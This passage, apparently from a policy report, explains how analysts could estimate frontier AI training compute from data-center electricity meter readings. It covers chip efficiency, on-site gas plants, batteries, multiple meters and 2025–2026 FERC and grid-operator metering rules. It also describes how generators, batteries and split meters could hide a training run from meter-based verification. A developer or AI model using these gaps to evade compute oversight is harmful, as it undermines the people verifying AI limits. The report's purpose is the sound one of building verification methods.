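Newer chips do more work with the same electricity when the software uses them well. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that when training DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, an Nvidia H100 reached 3.7 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, while the newer GB200 and GB300 reached 1.05 × 10¹⁵ and 1.23 × 10¹⁵.

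Nvidia rates each GPU at up to 1,200 W in a GB200 system and 1,400 W in a GB300 system. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.53 to include the rest of the server and by 1.14 for other computing equipment. With an overhead of 1.2, the totals are about 2.5 kW and 2.9 kW per GPU. (The factors come from the GB200, so the GB300 figure is less certain.)

Training can run slowly even on advanced chips. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that pre-training on Nvidia B300 chips ran at 21% of their theoretical speed in steady operation, and at 18% including the slow periods after restarts. At 18%, each chip performed about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, no more than the figure assumed for an H100.

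The high estimate rests on the assumption that a developer achieves 40% of a GB200's peak speed with 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes most frontier runs use. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) gives the peak for 16-bit numbers as 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the 8-bit peak is twice that. The next table applies each set of assumptions to the same 72,000 MWh.

| Chips and assumptions | Power per chip at the delivery point | Operations per second per chip | Total operations |
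|---|---|---|---|
| B300 at 18% of peak | 2.5 kW (assumed) | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| H100, starting assumptions | 1.68 kW | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| H100, average power during training | 1.25 kW | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| GB200, DeepSeek-V3 speed | 2.5 kW | 1.05 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| GB300, DeepSeek-V3 speed | 2.9 kW | 1.23 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| GB200 at 40% of 8-bit peak | 2.5 kW | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10²⁶ |

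The highest estimate is about five times the lowest. Training with 4-bit numbers could raise the highest estimate further. A facility overhead of 1.4 instead of 1.2 would lower every estimate by about 14%.

Knowing which chips a site uses would narrow the range, but the site can change its mix of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Omaha site has computing capacity equal to 199,000 H100s and 237 MW of computing equipment. It projects that the site will have the equivalent of 904,000 H100s and 395 MW of computing equipment in the third quarter of 2028. Computing capacity per megawatt would be 2.7 times as high, so an analyst who kept using the old conversion would greatly underestimate the computing used in later runs.

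The analyst also has to decide how much of the site's energy the run used. Subtracting the site's earlier load removes the power used by other work, but it also removes the power that the run's own servers drew while idle. In Chaudhary and colleagues' model, an idle server uses 17% as much power as a busy one. If training raised such servers' combined load by 100 MW, the run was using about 120 MW, and the estimate of its computing should be a fifth higher than one based on the 100 MW increase. This correction is unnecessary if the servers were switched off before the run.

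Reinforcement learning needs a separate calculation because it involves generating text, which is often limited by memory speed. Chips may therefore perform far fewer operations per second than in pre-training while still drawing substantial power. The rule being enforced would also have to specify whether operations used to generate answers count toward the training total. If they don't, the calculation would exclude most of the energy used in work like Olmo 3's final reasoning stages.

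These estimates assume that the developer is not hiding any work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power measurements alone only weakly limit how much computing a developer can hide.

For an honestly declared run, the uncertainty matters more at some thresholds than at others. Under the assumptions in the table, a 100 MW run would pass 10²⁶ operations after two to ten weeks, so a 30-day run at that power could fall on either side of that threshold. The same run would pass the 10²⁴ limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty after 4 to 17 hours, so even the lowest estimate would put a run of several days well above it.

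## On-site generation, batteries and multiple meters

An analyst can estimate a training run's energy from a billing meter only if all the electricity the run uses passes through that meter. At many large data centers, some of it does not. On-site gas turbines may supply part of the load, batteries may move energy from one hour to another, and a campus may have several supply lines, each with its own meter.

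### The balance at the delivery point

The billing meter records what the site exchanges with the grid:

metered import = site load − on-site generation − battery discharge + battery charging

Each term is the average power over the same interval. Generators and batteries on the customer's side are "behind the meter", so the meter records only their net effect. If the right-hand side is negative, the site is sending power to the grid, and the meter records that energy in its export channel.

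If a data center has a steady 150 MW load and a 100 MW gas plant running on site, its meter reads 50 MW. If the plant breaks down and takes three weeks to repair, the reading jumps to 150 MW, stays there for three weeks, then drops back to 50 MW. An analyst could date both changes to within about a minute and still wrongly attribute them to a change in computing.

| What happened | Site load | On-site generation | Meter reading |
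|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 150 MW | 100 MW | 50 MW |
| Gas plant fails | 150 MW | 0 MW | 150 MW |
| 100 MW training run starts | 250 MW | 100 MW | 150 MW |
| 100 MW run starts along with a second gas plant | 250 MW | 200 MW | 50 MW |
| 100 MW of computing stops | 50 MW | 100 MW | 50 MW exported |

A gas plant failure and a new training run produce the same reading on the import channel, and a run powered by its own new gas plant doesn't change the reading. On-site generation also makes the import channel understate the site's total energy use. Over 30 days of normal operation, this site uses 108,000 MWh, but the import channel records only 36,000 MWh. An analyst who estimated computing from the import alone would miss two-thirds of the total.

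Gas records could distinguish between the first two explanations. At 40% efficiency, a 100 MW plant burns about 6,000 MWh of gas a day, so the site's gas use would fall sharply on the day the plant failed. It would stay the same if a training run had started instead.

Smaller changes in generation can also make the meter data misleading. Gas turbines typically lose 0.5–1% of their output per 1 °C rise in air temperature. At 0.7%, a 100 MW plant produces about 10 MW less on an afternoon 15 °C hotter than its baseline. The site imports the difference, plus any extra power for cooling. An owner may also turn the plant down whenever grid power is cheaper than gas, which could give the site's grid imports a daily cycle that looks like inference even when it is running a steady training load.

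### Why data centers have their own power plants

Large data centers commonly generate power on this scale. Grid connections can take years, and a developer with chips ready to install may prefer to burn gas in the meantime. In July 2025, the Shelby County Health Department in Tennessee gave xAI a permit for 15 gas turbines, with a combined capacity of 247 MW, at its first Colossus data center in Memphis. The Greater Memphis Chamber had reported in May that the site also had 150 MW of Tesla batteries. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, a Texas air permit covers a gas plant of about 360 MW, a little under half of the site's 824 MW of computing capacity.

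A site that runs on its own generators at first has no utility record for that period. When the site connects to the grid and the owner shuts the generators down, the metered load rises quickly from zero to full load. That rise could come months after training began.

Standby generators matter less because they usually run only during outages and tests. If an operator runs a 50 MW building on its diesel generators for an hour-long test, four quarter-hour readings fall by 50 MW. The dip would look like a partial stop in training, even though the computers kept running.

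### What a battery can and cannot hide

Batteries that smooth the power swings within each training iteration barely change a 15-minute reading. For example, a training load might swing by 30 MW, spending half of each second 15 MW above its average and half 15 MW below. A battery that cancels this swing discharges at 7.5 MW, averaged over the full second. If it returns 90% of the energy it stores, it must charge at an average of 8.3 MW, so the meter reading rises by about 0.8 MW.

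Over longer periods, the battery is limited by how much energy it holds. Once a full battery has discharged, it has to recharge from the same supply. The most it can change an average reading is therefore its usable energy divided by the length of the period, or its power rating if that is lower. The last column of the table applies this to a battery that can deliver 100 MW for four hours, ignoring losses.

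| Period | Energy needed to replace 100 MW | Largest effect of a 400 MWh battery on the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.03 MWh | 100 MW |
| 15 minutes | 25 MWh | 100 MW |
| 4 hours | 400 MWh | 100 MW |
| 1 day | 2,400 MWh | 17 MW |
| 1 week | 16,800 MWh | 2.4 MW |
| 30 days | 72,000 MWh | 0.6 MW |

Powering a 100 MW training run for 30 days from stored energy would take 180 such batteries. That is more than 18,000 containers of about 3.9 MWh each, roughly the size of one of Tesla's large battery containers. A gas plant of the same power could supply the run for as long as fuel kept arriving. For a run that lasts weeks, an analyst should worry much more about generators than about batteries.

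A battery can still hide a training run's sudden start from the meter. Suppose a 100 MW run begins at full power, but the utility requires the site's import to rise evenly over eight hours. The battery has to supply 400 MWh to cover the difference, and the meter shows a gradual climb. Recharging the battery then takes about 444 MWh. At 20 MW, this keeps the import above its new level for about 22 hours, and an analyst might infer from the excess that a battery was involved.

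The battery's effect on the daily pattern is more serious. Flattening a smooth daily swing takes an amount of storage equal to

energy = (peak − trough) / 2 × 24 hours / π

By this formula, a 400 MWh battery could flatten a swing of about 100 MW between the busiest and quietest times of day. Owners have a commercial reason to do this, because a lower peak reduces the demand charge. A battery of this size could remove the daily cycle from a large inference site's meter record, leaving it as flat as a training site's. Weekly differences are harder to remove. If weekday load were 10 MW higher than weekend load, evening out the difference would take about 340 MWh, most of the battery's capacity.

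The batteries in an uninterruptible power supply are too small to change a data center's metered daily average by much. Supplying 300 MW for five minutes takes 25 MWh, which could change that average by about 1 MW.

### Several delivery points

Large campuses often have more than one supply line, so that a single fault cannot cut off the whole site. The analyst has to add the readings:

total import = import at meter 1 + import at meter 2 + …

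Suppose a 300 MW campus takes 150 MW from each of two separately metered lines. When the utility takes one line out of service, its meter falls to zero and the other rises to 300 MW, so the total stays the same. Someone with data from only one of the meters would see what looks like a 150 MW training run ending or starting.

The sum is accurate only if the meters' clocks agree. If they differ by a minute, the sum omits or double-counts one minute of the 150 MW that moves between lines, and the total for one quarter-hour is wrong by 10 MW. This spike or dip lasts a single interval, so it shouldn't be mistaken for a training run.

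Monthly peaks can't be added in the same way. If each line carries the whole campus for one day in the month, both meters record a peak of 300 MW. Adding the peaks gives 600 MW, twice the most the site ever used. To find the true peak, an analyst needs the interval readings from both meters. If two utilities supply the campus, their meters may use different interval lengths, and the analyst would then have to combine the shorter intervals to match the longer ones.

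Market rules determine when the operator combines the readings itself. ERCOT's December 2024 rules let a site subtract its load from its generation (netting) in a few physical arrangements. The simplest is a single connection to the grid. Netting across several connections generally requires them to be in the same substation or a common switchyard. If they share a switchyard, they can be no more than 400 yards apart, and the generators must be large enough to serve all the plant's load. ERCOT settles the site as a generator in intervals when it produced more than it used, and as a load when it used more.

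An account's readings may be calculated rather than measured. Where several owners share a power plant and the site as a whole draws power in an interval, ERCOT divides the consumption among their accounts using fixed ownership percentages. With shares of 25%, 50% and 25%, a net import of 52 MWh is recorded as 13, 26 and 13 MWh. If one owner's computers used 10 MWh more, all three accounts would rise, and that owner's account might show only a quarter of the increase. An analyst should find out whether an account has its own meter before drawing conclusions from its load.

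### Buildings with several tenants

Many data-center companies rent space to several customers and pay a single electricity bill. The utility's meter records the whole building, and the landlord uses private meters to divide the cost. Those private readings could be much more useful than the utility's for detecting training runs. For example, if a 200 MW campus's load normally varies with a standard deviation of 4 MW, and one tenant's 40 MW share with a standard deviation of 1 MW, a new 4 MW training run would be one standard deviation on the campus meter and four on the tenant's.

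A landlord's meters may not meet the utility's standards for accuracy, clock checks or record-keeping. The landlord may keep only monthly totals, and the tenants' contracts may limit who can see the readings. Any tenant can cause a rise in campus-wide power use, so dating the rise correctly doesn't identify the developer responsible.

Some developers rent whole buildings, which makes the meter data easier to interpret if each building has its own meter. The analyst still has to check that the meter covers exactly what the developer rents. For example, a cooling plant shared with a neighboring building might draw its power through that building's meter, and its power use would vary with the heat from both buildings.

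### Separate meters for generation and storage

Most of these problems have a simple remedy, which is to meter the generators and batteries separately and rearrange the balance:

site load = metered import + on-site generation + battery discharge − battery charging

In the example of the failed gas plant, the load was 50 + 100 = 150 MW before the failure and 150 + 0 = 150 MW after it, so the apparent run disappears. If both meters have a typical error of 0.35%, the combined error before the failure is about 0.4 MW, so accuracy isn't a serious obstacle. The meters do need matching intervals and well-synchronized clocks, and the generator's meter should record net output, which excludes the power used by the plant's own pumps and fans.

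Since March 2021, New York's grid operator, NYISO, has required a battery that shares a grid connection with a customer to have its own direct metering. NYISO receives separate hourly figures for the energy the battery delivers and the energy it takes, along with the customer's load excluding the battery. An analyst with those figures would not have to work out what the battery did.

The rule applies to storage registered as a resource in the New York market, so it probably doesn't cover a battery that a data center uses only to smooth its own load. Gas generation at the same site would still need a separate meter. The figures are only hourly, but NYISO also requires storage in the market to send live readings about every six seconds, which could help if someone saved them.

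ERCOT's rules require the utility to meter a battery's charging separately from all other load and generation when the battery buys energy to resell later. If the battery's design makes it impossible to separate charging from the power used by its own cooling and controls, the owner may calculate that auxiliary load from internal sensors. The owner sends the result to the utility's meter, which stores it in 15-minute intervals. An officer of the company must vouch for the calculation every year, and an independent engineer must confirm that it does not understate the load. A verification body could audit data from a developer's own sensors in the same way.

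ERCOT also allows a customer behind a power plant's grid connection to leave the netting arrangement and have its own settlement meter. The utility, the plant's owner and every other customer behind that connection must agree. This may be the best arrangement for an analyst, since the meter would measure the data center's load directly.

A change to the same rules, not yet in force in the December 2024 version, would require a separate meter for each large load that is behind a generator's connection and adjusts its consumption on ERCOT's instructions. Data centers of this kind would then produce a cleaner record, although their load would also rise and fall for reasons unrelated to training. Another pending change would require ERCOT to publish a list of power plants that share private networks with customers and update it at least monthly. The list would give each plant's capacity but no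 confidential information about the loads, so an investigator could use it to find out where to ask for generation data.

### The 2026 federal orders

In the rest of the United States, FERC is still settling the metering rules for these sites. In December 2025, it ordered PJM to write rules for "co-located load", a customer that connects on a power plant's side of the plant's link to the grid. The order requires separate metering of the load and its generators, according to the law firm Akerman's summary, *FERC Directs PJM to Establish New Rules and Guidelines for Co-Located Load*. In a July presentation, PJM (2026) reported that FERC had also accepted a condition that bars existing power plants from beginning to serve co-located load until the metering is in service.

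PJM had proposed to develop metering and live-data requirements for co-located loads, possibly similar to those for generators. FERC declined to adopt the proposal in its *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (June 18, 2026) because PJM had not supplied enough detail. FERC gave PJM 60 days to file rules that would let PJM monitor how much these customers use the transmission system and limit what they take from it, but did not specify an interval length or an accuracy class.

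PJM then asked for 90 more days to finish parts of its response, as FERC (2026) recorded in August. Grid operators' wider reforms, filed in November, mostly covered how large loads connect and who pays. Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that PJM proposed to study new loads and new generators in a single one-year review, while other operators focused on flexible loads, customers that bring their own generation, and cost transparency.

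Some of the charges in the June order nevertheless depend on finer data than the hourly data PJM needs to settle ordinary load. Customers can now reserve a fixed amount of transmission, called contract demand, and FERC approved a penalty for each hour in which a customer exceeds that amount during at least one 5-minute interval. Enforcing the penalty requires 5-minute readings of net import. FERC also told PJM to charge these customers for two grid services, second-by-second balancing and restarting after a blackout, according to their gross load, which includes the part their own generators supply. PJM therefore also needs some measure of gross load. An analyst would want both kinds of data, though the gross-load figures might be much less frequent.

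Contract demand can also change how a generator failure appears in the meter data. Suppose the 150 MW data center has reserved only 50 MW and loses its 100 MW gas plant. Its control equipment must keep the import at or below 50 MW, so the site has to shut down 100 MW of computing unless it has another source. The meter would read 50 MW before and after the shutdown, so the data would not show that computing was interrupted. If the owner instead arranged extra, interruptible transmission service for the outage, the reading would rise to 150 MW, as in the original example. An analyst therefore needs the transmission contract as well as the generator's readings.

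Owners have strong reasons to respect the limit, because PJM can suspend the service for up to 120 days the first time the control equipment malfunctions and must end the agreement the second time. PJM also expects customers who combine firm and interruptible service to take them on separate feeders, the cables that leave the substation. An investigator might therefore have to add two records together at a site that would otherwise have had one.

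The June order also restricts netting for transmission charges, with a threshold of 50 MW at one location, according to Blank Rome's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation, and Large Load* (2026). Sites below the threshold would have less reason to meter their generation in detail. Under the H100 assumptions used earlier, a 50 MW load could perform 10²⁵ operations in about ten days.

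On the same day, FERC told the other grid operators it regulates to defend their rules or propose changes. In California's case, FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer of at least 50 MW, connected above 69 kV, at a single site "behind one or more points of interconnection". A campus could not avoid the definition by splitting its supply among several meters. (The definition leaves out loads that share a connection with a power plant, which the order covers separately.)

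FERC objected that California's definition of gross load leaves out whatever a customer's own generators or batteries supply. It was also concerned that CAISO's rules require neither live data from large loads nor equipment, such as phasor measurement units, to record changes in load too fast for ordinary monitoring. These findings are preliminary, and CAISO may persuade FERC that some of the changes to the rules are unnecessary.

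Phasor measurement units commonly report 30 or 60 times a second, fast enough to follow the iteration cycle. If FERC's concern leads to a requirement, instruments that can detect training might be installed at some delivery points for grid stability, without any AI rule. They would still measure only the net flow, so a battery that smoothed the cycle behind the meter could remove the signal used to detect training.
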